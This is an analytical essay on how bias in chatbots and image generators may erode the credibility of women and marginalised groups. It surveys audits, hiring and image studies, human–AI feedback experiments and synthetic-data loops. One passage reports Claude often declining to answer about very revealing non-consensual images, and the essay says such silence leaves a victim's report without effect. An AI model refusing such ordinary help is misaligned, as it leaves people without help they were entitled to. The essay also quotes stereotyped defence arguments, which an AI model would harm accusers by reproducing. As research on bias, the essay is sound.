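Stereotypes should lead most directly to disbelief when the output is about someone's accusation. Researchers use the term "rape myths" for widespread false beliefs that excuse sexual violence or blame its victims. Some of these myths concern credibility, such as the belief that women often invent accusations, and others concern blame, such as the belief that victims invite attacks by the way they dress.

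Peleg-Koriat and colleagues (2026), in *Reproduced by the Machine*, looked for rape myths in chatbots' answers about intimate images shared without consent. According to the medical education site Omnicuris, they gave ten invented scenarios to Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios varied in the length of the relationship, the victim's role and how revealing the images were. All four models held the perpetrator mainly responsible. Grok's answers matched the myths most closely, especially in the more complicated scenarios, and Gemini's matched them least. Claude often declined to answer when the images were very revealing.

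People respond much as Grok does. In an experiment described in *Perceptions of victim and offender culpability in non-consensual distribution of intimate images*, participants thought the offender highly blameworthy whether the victim had taken the pictures herself or he had taken them secretly, but they also blamed victims who had taken the pictures themselves. Grok may therefore have learned a common human attitude.

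But blaming a victim is different from disbelieving her. Someone can believe her whole account and still think she was foolish to take the pictures. Claude's silence is closer to the declines in the urn game. When a victim asks for advice and gets no answer, her report has had no effect, even though she hasn't been called a liar.

A study of Greek criminal law, *The biased co-counsel*, bears more directly on credibility. Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos (2026) had GPT-5 play an experienced defence lawyer whose client denies a charge of rape. The client and the accuser knew each other socially or professionally, both had been drinking, there was no immediate medical evidence of force, and the accuser went to the police 48 hours later. The prompt asked for a full defence strategy, including ten reasons why a false or exaggerated accusation might arise and ten further facts that could affect how coherent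 the story seemed to a judge. The versions of the prompt differed only in whether the accuser was a woman, a man or a transgender woman. Each version was run 30 times, always in a new conversation.

The table shows how many of the 30 answers contained each element. The first six rows are motives for a false accusation, and the last three are facts that might affect how coherent the story seemed.

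| Element of the defence | Woman | Man | Transgender woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from partner or family | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| Sabotaging the client's career | 8 | 26 | 10 |
| Money or a civil claim | 4 | 22 | 9 |
| Revenge | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Activism | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Validating or coping with an identity | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Acting normally afterwards | 29 | 12 | 14 |
| Wording of the story changing over time | 5 | 9 | 26 |
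| Advice from activists or other third parties | 8 | 4 | 24 |

GPT-5 also proposed looking into the accuser's medical and psychological history in about 80 per cent of its answers about transgender women, but rarely in its answers about the others.

The prompt asked for reasons to disbelieve the accuser, so it reveals little that GPT-5 supplied them, just as NewsGuard's requests for propaganda mostly measured whether chatbots followed instructions. The differences between accusers are more informative, because the facts were the same. A professional acquaintance makes a career motive equally plausible for all three, yet GPT-5 suggested one for 26 men and only 8 women. The facts don't mention activism, so when GPT-5 suggested that a transgender woman had made her accusation for political reasons, its only basis was her identity.

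Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because "transgender woman" draws attention to gender identity in a way that "woman" does not. If "cisgender woman" also prompted talk of activism, the cause would be the label, not the group. The researchers also drew their keywords from the answers they were counting, and could presumably tell which accuser each answer concerned, so the counts may be slightly inflated. But stricter counting is unlikely to eliminate a difference of 19 to 1.

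Some of their conclusions go too far. They write that GPT-5 essentially abandoned the Greek Penal Code when the accuser was transgender, although their own results show a similar spread of legal arguments for all three accusers. They also say the model completely ignored the scientific evidence about alcohol, but in nearly every answer it listed toxicology among the missing facts that would help to settle the case.

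The study's main limitation as evidence of testimonial injustice is that the prompt asked for ten reasons to doubt every accuser. The results therefore show that GPT-5 attacks different people's credibility in different ways, but not that it attacks anyone's more. A court might find "activists coached her" more persuasive than "her family pressured her", or it might find it absurd. Researchers could test this by having mock jurors read the same testimony followed by one of the three kinds of defence. They could also ask Greek defence lawyers what arguments they would make unaided, since a lawyer who would use the activism argument may think of it without a chatbot.

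### Invented careers

Stereotypes can also affect credibility through qualifications. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although working women and men don't differ systematically in age according to the US census. Famous women on the film database IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger in their pictures than famous men. In production and service jobs, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but younger in Google's pictures.

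Language models also associate women with being younger and less experienced than men. Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small ChatGPT model from 2024, write 34,560 résumés for applicants in 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

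The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100 and gave older applicants higher scores. Each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, so an age difference of 30 years would add about 1.2 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. This effect is small, but it could change the order of closely matched applicants if an employer ranks thousands. Young women scored higher than young men, so the scores weren't simply biased against women.

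The missing experience matters more for credibility than the scores do, because readers rightly treat experience as evidence of competence. If a chatbot takes most of a year off a woman's career, a reader will think she knows slightly less than she does, so a stereotype in the output could cause a credibility deficit even if the reader isn't prejudiced. The applicants in this experiment were invented, however, and a real applicant would supply her own dates. The danger is greater when a chatbot writes about someone who isn't there to correct it, for example when a conference organiser has it draft a speaker's biography.

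Other documents show smaller differences. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* found no significant difference in length or broad measures of language between letters for women and men applying to train as orthopaedic surgeons. The letters differed in some narrower categories, such as personal pronouns and words about helping others, but it is unclear whether anyone selecting applicants would notice.

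*The Gendered, Epistemic Injustices of Generative AI* (2025) argues from three case studies that biased answers about leadership and the workplace reinforce stereotypes and lead to injustices offline. Case studies can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a certain kind of answer and suggest what to test next, but three can't show how often it happens. Unless a case includes a matching request about a man, it also can't show that the chatbot treats women worse. To connect an answer with an injustice offline, researchers would have to follow a reader who acted on that answer.

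The article also argues that gaps in data about women marginalise their experiences in shared knowledge. This is a claim about hermeneutical rather than testimonial injustice, because it could be true even if everyone believed everything women said.

Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, borrows the term "epistemic friction" from the philosopher José Medina for the useful clash between perspectives that lets people notice what their own misses. She worries that chatbots reduce this friction by turning everybody's writing into the same smooth prose, in which dominant views prevail. Readers would then have fewer chances to discover that somebody with a different life sees the matter differently.

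This worry seems reasonable, but smoother prose could raise a speaker's credibility as well as hide their perspective. Some language models rate people who write in African American Language less favourably. If readers do too, they may take a complaint more seriously when a chatbot has rewritten it in mainstream English. Ramsoomair also argues that stereotyped output shapes how people see reality and so helps to marginalise some groups further. She does not measure whether readers of such output believe anyone less, so her argument makes that effect plausible but does not establish it.

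### How "a judge" gets a face

Unlike a sentence about a judge, a photorealistic picture of one has to show the person's sex, age and skin colour, so an image generator must fill in whichever of these the prompt leaves out. As it removes noise, it moves towards details that often accompanied the word "judge" in training, and each detail that appears makes others more likely. A high guidance scale can push the picture further towards a man, and so can training captions that mention gender mainly when it is unusual for the job.

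A single picture is poor evidence of a stereotype. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses official figures in which women are 34 per cent of American judges, so an image generator that matched those figures would still draw a man about two times in three when asked for a judge.

The best-known early audits date from 2023. As Gupta and Brown recount, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew people in various jobs according to historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) reports that, in Bianchi and colleagues' tests, requesting pictures that contradicted the stereotypes had only a limited effect. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues examined 150 occupations in several generators and found that men and white people dominated the pictures.

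Gupta and Brown tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion were any better. They generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions, using requests such as "a photo of a judge". Men appeared in 77 per cent of the pictures from each of the two oldest versions, 81 per cent from the next, SDXL, and 70 per cent from the newest, SD 3 Medium. Women hold 48 per cent of American science jobs but made up between 1 and 18 per cent of the pictured scientists, depending on the version. Judges had the highest share of faces classified as white, at 69 per cent.

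Men also made up 58 per cent of the people pictured in the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown chose because women have historically dominated them. About 82 per cent of American social workers are women, but in two of the versions only about 22 per cent of the social workers pictured were women. If the models were exaggerating the real workforce, they would have shown more women in these jobs than there really are. They seem instead to draw a man unless the word for the job is very strongly associated with women.

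Gupta and Brown's method has some problems. They classified the pictures with software set to return an answer even if it found no face, and checked only 50 pictures by hand, though the software was right about 48 of them. They also generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, which is smaller than SDXL and SD 3 Medium were built to produce. This may have affected the comparison between versions, but it is unlikely to explain why so few scientists were women.

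More recent commercial generators don't all share this default. In January 2026, Balestri generated 3,200 pictures from four requests that mentioned no job: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 94 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71 per cent of the time. The OpenAI model was also very sensitive to wording, drawing a man for 99 per cent of requests for "a human being" but a woman for 73 per cent of requests for "someone". Testing only one of those phrases would have suggested a strong bias towards either men or women.

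Software classified about 96 per cent of the faces from each model as white. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because Gemini's pictures averaged between 4 and 5 on a ten-point skin-tone scale, where 10 is the darkest. Makeup and warm lighting probably explain some of the darker tones, but the software may also have labelled some ambiguous faces as white. Gemini's tendency to depict women is not evidence that it associates them with expertise, since none of the requests mentioned expertise.

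*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* bears more directly on expertise. It compared 100 pictures of each leadership role from each of three image generators with the people who run American hospitals. The table gives the percentage of men.

| Role | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | Real hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100 | 96 | 68 | 73 |
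| Chief financial officer | 100 | 84 | 42 | 65 |
| Chief medical officer | 100 | 91 | 53 | 86 |
| Chief nursing officer | 46 | 7 | 38 | 9 |

DALL-E never drew a woman in the first three roles, but nearly half of its nursing chiefs were men. Midjourney exaggerated the real imbalance in every role. Google's Imagen came much closer to an even split in every role. It overrepresented women among medical chiefs and underrepresented them among nursing chiefs. This is consistent with Google having pushed the model towards balance, though the pictures alone can't prove that it did.

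Which of these counts as biased depends on the standard. If the standard is the actual workforce, Imagen misrepresents medical chiefs more than Midjourney does. Someone who thinks pictures should show girls what they could become may prefer Imagen's. For testimonial injustice, the relevant standard is whether the pictures make a real woman in the role seem less believable when she speaks. It is easy to see how DALL-E's pictures could do that, but harder to see how Imagen's pictures of medical chiefs could.

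### Overcorrection

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users shared its pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, an error researchers call overcorrection.

Google's mistake was a common one. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that methods for making pictures more diverse often produce implausible results when a request concerns a particular period or culture. Adobe's generator, Firefly, drew more diverse people but took too little account of context. Results were better when a language model considered the context before adding details to the request. Overall, the generators tested still showed too little diversity.

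Context can be hard to judge, even for researchers. *FairImagen* (2025) tests the prompt "a middle ages blacksmith". One earlier method added women to the pictures, while the paper's own method kept the smiths male, a result the paper presents as historically accurate. Most medieval smiths were men, but some were women, so a generator that never draws a female smith is also slightly wrong.

Asking for diversity in the prompt can replace one uniform default with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested five image generators with ordinary prompts and with prompts worded to encourage diversity. Given the diversity prompts, Grok-2 often drew only women as chief executives, software engineers and teachers, and it drew few or no white people in several occupations. DALL-E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers. FLUX.1-dev's images changed less, and the changes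 varied by role.

A likely reason is that a generator usually makes each picture separately. One picture of one person can't be diverse, so the model can follow the instruction only by drawing somebody unexpected, and it does the same the next time. To get women in 34 per cent of pictures of judges, software would have to add "female" to a random 34 per cent of the requests and "male" to the rest. Someone would still have to decide the percentage and which requests to leave unchanged.

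In January 2026, Balestri generated 1,600 pictures of an unspecified person with Google's model, and classification software labelled none of them as Black. The Gemini episode therefore doesn't show that image generators are now too diverse, and anyone who remembers only its German soldiers would probably guess wrongly about the current default. Balestri used the interface for developers, though, and the chatbot may alter people's requests in ways that the interface does not.

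Overcorrection might itself cause credibility deficits. For example, a student might ask for a picture of the United States Senate in 1850 and get one that includes women and Black men, who could not have been senators then. If the student believes the picture is accurate, they may think that people who were excluded from politics exaggerated in their accounts. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to care about historical accuracy that doesn't depend on disliking diversity.

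### From stereotype to disbelief

Most audits only count the people in the pictures. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight generators, acknowledges that it didn't measure effects on how people judge one another and calls measuring them the essential next step.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 27 image generators using requests that never mentioned beauty. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures to compare, human raters found the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people. The generators also made some groups more attractive than others. On the two main automated measures, generated White faces scored 0.61 and 0.74 standardised units above generated Black faces. The gaps in photographs of real people were only 0.23 and 0.38, so bias in the measures can't explain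 the whole difference.

Alvero and colleagues point out that, in earlier research, people judged attractive faces to be more competent and trustworthy. If image generators make White faces more attractive than Black ones, people might therefore trust the White faces more. This bias would affect real people's credibility only if it carried over from generated faces to real ones.

Alvero and colleagues tested whether generated faces affect judgements of real people. They had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw profiles with AI-generated faces, which the researchers had chosen for their attractiveness, while others saw ordinary or retouched photographs. All participants also rated the same twelve real candidates. Those who had seen the AI faces rated these candidates 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness than those who had seen ordinary photographs,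 who gave an average rating of about 5.2. The AI-face group would have interviewed 72.5 per cent of the candidates, compared with 77.4 per cent for the ordinary-photograph group. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to supplying the missing step, but it has limitations. The reported effect is an average over all the real candidates, so it doesn't show whether trust fell more for Black candidates than for White ones, or for women than for men. An equal drop for everyone would not involve identity prejudice. Participants also rated how trustworthy a candidate seemed, not whether they believed something the candidate had said. A researcher could address the first problem by comparing the drop across groups of candidates, with enough participants to detect a difference.

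In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge a stereotype differently when they think it comes from a machine. Spanish-speaking participants read gender-biased statements based on Google's autocomplete suggestions, along with unbiased facts written by people. Some participants learned that AI had generated part of the material, but this changed neither how much they agreed with the statements nor how quickly they answered.

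Kay and colleagues assume that readers take AI output to be objective and authoritative. If they do, the label should have increased agreement, but it didn't. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less carefully than human writing, but their result is equally consistent with people examining both in the same way. Agreeing with a stereotype about women is also different from refusing to believe a particular woman.

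None of these studies measured whether stereotyped output makes people believe members of a group less. An experiment to do so would be fairly simple. Half the participants would look at generated pictures of judges who are nearly all men, and the other half at pictures with equal numbers of women and men. Everyone would then read the same legal opinion, attributed at random to a male or a female judge, and say how likely it was to be correct. If *c* is the average credibility that participants give, the effect of the pictures is:

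(*c*ₘₐₙ − *c*woman after mostly male pictures) − (*c*ₘₐₙ − *c*woman after balanced pictures)

Suppose the male judge gets 70 per cent in both groups, while the female judge gets 66 per cent after the mostly male pictures and 69 per cent after the balanced ones. The gap is 4 percentage points in the first group and 1 in the second, so the effect is 3 percentage points. Subtracting the second gap matters because participants may trust male judges more before they see any pictures. The statement should also be about law, since a stereotype about judges could lower a woman's credibility on legal questions without affecting whether people believe her about a car accident.

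The effect of a short session would probably be small. Most adults have seen pictures of male judges all their lives, and twenty more are unlikely to change their minds much. A null result would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of years of exposure. Repeating the experiment with a job that participants know nothing about would be more informative, because generated pictures could supply most of their idea of what people in that job look like.

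## Feedback loops between outputs, readers and training data

Kay and colleagues think that generative AI's discrediting of marginalised groups reinforces itself. This could happen through three loops, any of which could occur without the others. Readers might absorb a prejudice from a model's output, then judge people and write about them accordingly. Developers might train new models on the output of old ones. People whom chatbots treat badly might stop using them, or stop telling them certain things, so that later models learn less from those people. Researchers have demonstrated parts of these loops in experiments, but nobody seems to have traced a credibility deficit through a complete loop in a deployed system.

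### Readers who learn a model's bias

The best evidence that outputs change readers comes from the experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which had 1,401 participants.

In the first experiment, fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad. Fifty new participants then did the same task, but after giving each answer they saw the program's answer and could change their own.

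The new participants started with no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with the program, their first answer was "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, rising from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before they saw the program's response to the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it. In a parallel version, people took the program's place in the middle stage and passed on the original bias at about its original size. The participants who saw their answers learned no measurable bias.

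The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot gave it correct answers and switched 3 per cent of them to "more sad", it learned a bias of exactly 3 percentage points. When they gave it random answers, 53 per cent of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, has much the same effect. A chatbot that samples its words would probably exaggerate less, so the effect may not be the same size in chatbots.

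Another experiment used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew White men for 85 per cent of requests for a financial manager. From photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, the 100 participants repeatedly chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group viewed fractals. Both groups then repeated the task.

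The generated pictures raised the share of choices that went to White men from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The pictures therefore seem to have shifted about 7 choices in 100, though in such a small experiment the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 13. A fall in the share that went to Asian women accounted for more than half of White men's gain.

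Glickman and Sharot replicated this result in a follow-up with a slightly different task, but they didn't test how long the effect lasts. Participants answered the same question just before and just after seeing the pictures, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint. Choosing who looks like a financial manager also differs from doubting a Black woman's advice about a pension.

Outputs can also improve people's judgement. In one experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although Glickman and Sharot measured equally strong influence from both. People may therefore not notice when they are learning a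 bias.

In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) tried to use this influence to counter gender stereotypes. They found that AI-assisted writing can make evaluations of job candidates less biased.

Chatbots may be better at strengthening stereotypes that people already lean towards than at creating new beliefs. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments with 2,774 American adults. In some of them, a chatbot's answer included the familiar stereotype about gender and mathematics, and politically conservative women thought the stereotype more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men didn't show this effect, although liberal women showed a similar indirect effect for another stereotype that they were more inclined to believe.

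### Believing a system over a person

A reader who learns a stereotype may still believe the next person they meet. A credibility deficit could arise if the reader trusts the system's output over what that person says. Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment is somewhat relevant here because they misled some participants about the source of their partner's answers. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when their partner disagreed.

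| Real source of the partner's answers | Told it was AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| People | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The label on an answer mattered much more than its real source. Participants deferred to other people's answers nearly three times as often when they believed the answers came from a machine. Kay and colleagues assume that readers treat AI as authoritative, and this result supports that assumption better than the propaganda survey in their own paper does.

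Serrano and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AI label didn't change how much people agreed with gender-biased statements. The results may differ because people already have opinions about women, but no settled opinion about twelve faces they saw for half a second. If so, people will defer to a machine most readily when they have little else to go on. Doctors seeing a new patient and jurors listening to a stranger are often in that position.

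In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, participants saw an AI's estimates of other people's emotions, and their own impressions of those people changed to match. A program that labelled a distressed witness as calm might therefore make her seem less sincere, even to someone who could see her face.

People don't always trust AI more than humans. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play economic games in pairs and found that players became less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions. This result is compatible with Glickman and Sharot's, because trusting a partner to share money is different from trusting a source to get facts right.

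Readers may also trust a chatbot more on some questions about a person than on others. *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* describes three studies of whether people associate AI with judgements of competence more than with judgements of morality. If they do, chatbot output that casts doubt on a patient's understanding of her symptoms could do more damage than output that casts doubt on her honesty.

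People sometimes ask a model to judge credibility for them. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru et al. compared six models' ratings of news sites with experts' ratings. The ratings largely agreed, but the models seemed to rely on associations between words and tended to mistake the form of a text for its reliability. A model that judged complaints this way would favour people who write like officials. Loru et al. suggest that delegating these judgements may also change how people evaluate information themselves.

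None of these experiments varied a person's identity while making participants choose between that person's own account and a machine's version of it. A researcher could give participants a patient's description of her symptoms and a conflicting AI summary, changing only the patient's race. Identity prejudice would be affecting whom participants believed if they sided with the summary more often when the patient was Black, but not if they did so equally often whatever her race.

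### Outputs that become training data

In the second loop, generated text and pictures accumulate on the web, where crawlers collect them for training data regardless of what readers believe. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images in circulation. Developers also generate training data on purpose, because it is cheap and they can make as much as they want.

A simple model shows when this might matter. Suppose that texts express doubt about women's statements more often than about men's, and call the difference in percentage points the gap. Let *h* be the gap in what people write, *s* the share of the next training set that is synthetic (produced by a model), and *a* the amplification factor, by which a model multiplies the gap in its training data. Then:

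next gap = (1 − *s*)*h* + *s* × *a* × (current gap)

If *s* × *a* is below 1, the gap settles at (1 − *s*)*h* / (1 − *s* × *a*). The table starts from a gap of 10 points and keeps *h* at 10. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these values for a real chatbot.

| Amplification factor (*a*) | Synthetic share (*s*) | Gap after five rounds | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
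| 1.2 | 80% | 17.4 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 20.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 30% or 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Human writing pulls the gap back towards *h* in every round, so a moderate amount of synthetic data does little harm even if models exaggerate the gap. Once *s* × *a* reaches 1, the gap grows without limit, though in reality it could not exceed 100 points. For *a* = 1.2, this happens when about 83 per cent of the data is synthetic. A model that reproduces the gap without exaggerating it leaves it unchanged at any share of synthetic data below 100 per cent. If post-training makes a model's output less prejudiced than its data, the loop narrows the gap.

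The gap can also grow slowly. With 80 per cent synthetic data, it takes about 17 rounds to get halfway from 10 to 50. If each round is a new generation of models, developers would have time to notice the growth, provided someone was measuring the gap.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a more general limit. Suppose that each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the current model, and that no model's bias differs from that of its training data by more than δ. Then the model's bias never moves further from the original human level than:

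(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

Since *k*/(*m* + *k*) is the synthetic share of the new data, this limit equals δ/(1 − *s*). If δ is 2 points, bias can rise by at most 2.9 points when 30 per cent of new data is synthetic, and by at most 10 points when 80 per cent is. Under the simple model, the gap in the model's own output eventually rises by a similar 3.1 points at 30 per cent, but by 50 points at 80 per cent.

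The simple model and Taori and Hashimoto's proof disagree because they treat exaggeration differently. In the simple model, a factor of 1.2 adds 2 points to a gap of 10 but 10 points to a gap of 50. The proof assumes that a model never adds more than δ, however biased its data is. It therefore matters a great deal whether real models exaggerate in proportion to the gap or by at most a fixed amount, at least if most training data is synthetic.

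Taori and Hashimoto argue that models stay closer to their training data when their outputs resemble samples from it. They imagine indistinguishable pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors. A program that always picks the most likely label will label every new picture a nurse, so the next training set will contain too many nurses. In their experiments on language models, retraining increased toxic and repetitive text, but sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words.

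### Experiments with repeated training

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested the loop on text. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the "seeded" versions, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, so people had written about half the text. In the "few-shot" versions, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The researchers either kept training the same model or restarted each round from an earlier copy.

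After each round, they tested how often the model correctly identified the profession in real biographies of men and women. For each profession, they squared the difference in accuracy between men and women, then averaged the results, so a higher score means a larger gap.

| Round | Same model, seeded | Same model, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human data) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
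| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap was above its starting level in every round of all four versions. After the first round, the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen by less than 2 points in each version. Proskurina and colleagues therefore seem right that bias can grow before other damage is obvious.

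The later rounds are harder to interpret. The few-shot version that kept training the same model ended near its original gap, but by then it scored 24.6 per cent on the knowledge test, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. Its smaller gap probably reflects a model that was breaking down rather than becoming fairer. The scores also vary a good deal between rounds, so single differences mean little. In the restarted seeded version, nearly all the rise came in the first round, so the gap seems more likely to settle than to keep growing.

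Image models can deteriorate much further. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained each new image generator or classifier on the output of earlier ones. In an experiment on celebrity faces that used only synthetic data, one gender eventually disappeared from the generated images. In the simple model, this corresponds to *s* = 1, where any amplification above 1 grows without limit. An even mix of human and synthetic data greatly slowed the decline.

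Many of these models became useless as well as unfair. In one test, the accuracy of programs that identified gender from faces fell from 57 per cent, already poor for a two-way choice, to chance within ten generations. It was also hard to predict which group would dominate. With a dataset of coloured digits, the generated pictures drifted towards a shape like an 8, split about equally between the majority and minority colour groups. A commercial developer would presumably notice failures this severe, so smaller changes in a model that still works are more worrying.

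Such changes could be easy to miss. Wyllie and colleagues found that a classifier checked only against its predecessor's labels appeared almost perfectly accurate and showed no unfairness on one of their main measures. Developers would need to keep some of the original human data for testing.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found no uniform increase in bias. They took nearly 2.8 million captioned web pictures and replaced between 20 and 100 per cent of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They then trained models to match pictures with captions. As the synthetic share rose, the performance gap between age groups widened, one gender gap narrowed, and a skin-tone gap didn't change. Half of the results showed no clear trend. In a separate test of two captioning programs, a measure of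 skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one but did not rise overall in the other.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the original pictures may have been about as biased as the generated ones. The portion with labels for skin tone had ten times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces, which may have kept later models from learning gender or age from them. This accidental benefit would disappear as image generators improved.

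Chen and colleagues may also have kept *a* close to 1 by reusing captions as prompts, which nearly eliminated amplification in Seshadri and colleagues' tests. People who post generated pictures online probably write shorter prompts, so contamination of real training data could be worse. Chen and colleagues tested only one round of replacement.

*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) found similarly mixed results for image classifiers. Changes in bias depended on the dataset, the type of model, the quality of the image generator and other factors.

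*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains why synthetic data could silence minorities. Models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data, so the text they generate tends to leave out unusual perspectives, and a model trained on that text may learn an exaggerated version of the original bias. The survey also states that each round of such training compounds the bias. This claim fits Wyllie and colleagues' results fairly well, but it is too strong as a general rule, given the evidence from Proskurina and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues.

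None of these experiments measured credibility. Researchers could test it more closely by starting with medical notes that use "claims" more often for one group of patients than for another, then counting the word after each round of retraining. They could also run the urn game on each new model, because a model may change how it writes about a group without changing how much weight it gives that group's reports.

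Successive versions of Stable Diffusion provide a rough check outside the laboratory. A strong feedback loop should have steadily raised the share of men in pictures of workers, but Gupta and Brown found this share was lowest in the newest version. This is weak evidence either way, because developers change many things between versions and the training data may have included very few generated pictures.

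### How developers can limit synthetic data

The simplest protection is to keep *s* low. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers started watermarking the output of their machine translation system because they were worried about training it on its own translations. This shows that developers have taken the second loop seriously, but not that the loop had made their translations more prejudiced. Such a watermark mainly helps a company recognise its own output. Recognising text from other companies' models requires a shared watermark or a program that detects machine writing from its style.

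Companies publish little about how they filter such text, so outsiders can't estimate *s* for a commercial chatbot. Filters for accidental contamination also don't address the data that developers generate on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that these datasets are usually too large to audit in full.

Removing text because a machine wrote it can also be a mistake. If a model's output is less prejudiced than human writing, deleting it widens the gap. A filter that recognised machine writing by its style might also delete a real complaint that someone had polished with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues recommend filtering data for bias whether or not it contains generated images, which seems more sensible when the aim is to reduce prejudice.

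Wyllie and colleagues assembled training batches with roughly equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and label. This made classifiers fairer on three of their four datasets, at least by some measures. It failed on the fourth because the image generator produced too few adequate pictures of people who weren't white to fill the quotas.

### People who stop speaking

In 2011, the philosopher Kristie Dotson described testimonial smothering, in which a speaker leaves something out because her audience seems unable or unwilling to understand it properly. On Dotson's account, the omitted part must be risky to say, and the audience's failure must come, or appear to come, from a harmful kind of ignorance. For example, a Black woman might not mention her partner's violence if she expects listeners to treat it as proof of what they already believe about Black men. Nobody disbelieves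 her, because she withholds the testimony herself. This differs from Fricker's pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which others fail to ask for the speaker's testimony.

Some chatbot users have a reason to withhold details about themselves. When Arnold and colleagues described a reporter as Black, some models ignored the report more often, and when Haq and Saldías had a user say he was Black, one model asked for more explanation. Users who notice this may stop mentioning their race. The omission usually does them little harm, but it can matter in medicine. Sickle cell disease, for example, is much more common among people of African descent. Whether this withholding is testimonial smothering in Dotson's full sense depends on whether a model's failure can come from harmful ignorance. Either way, any later model trained on these conversations will lack the details that users left out.

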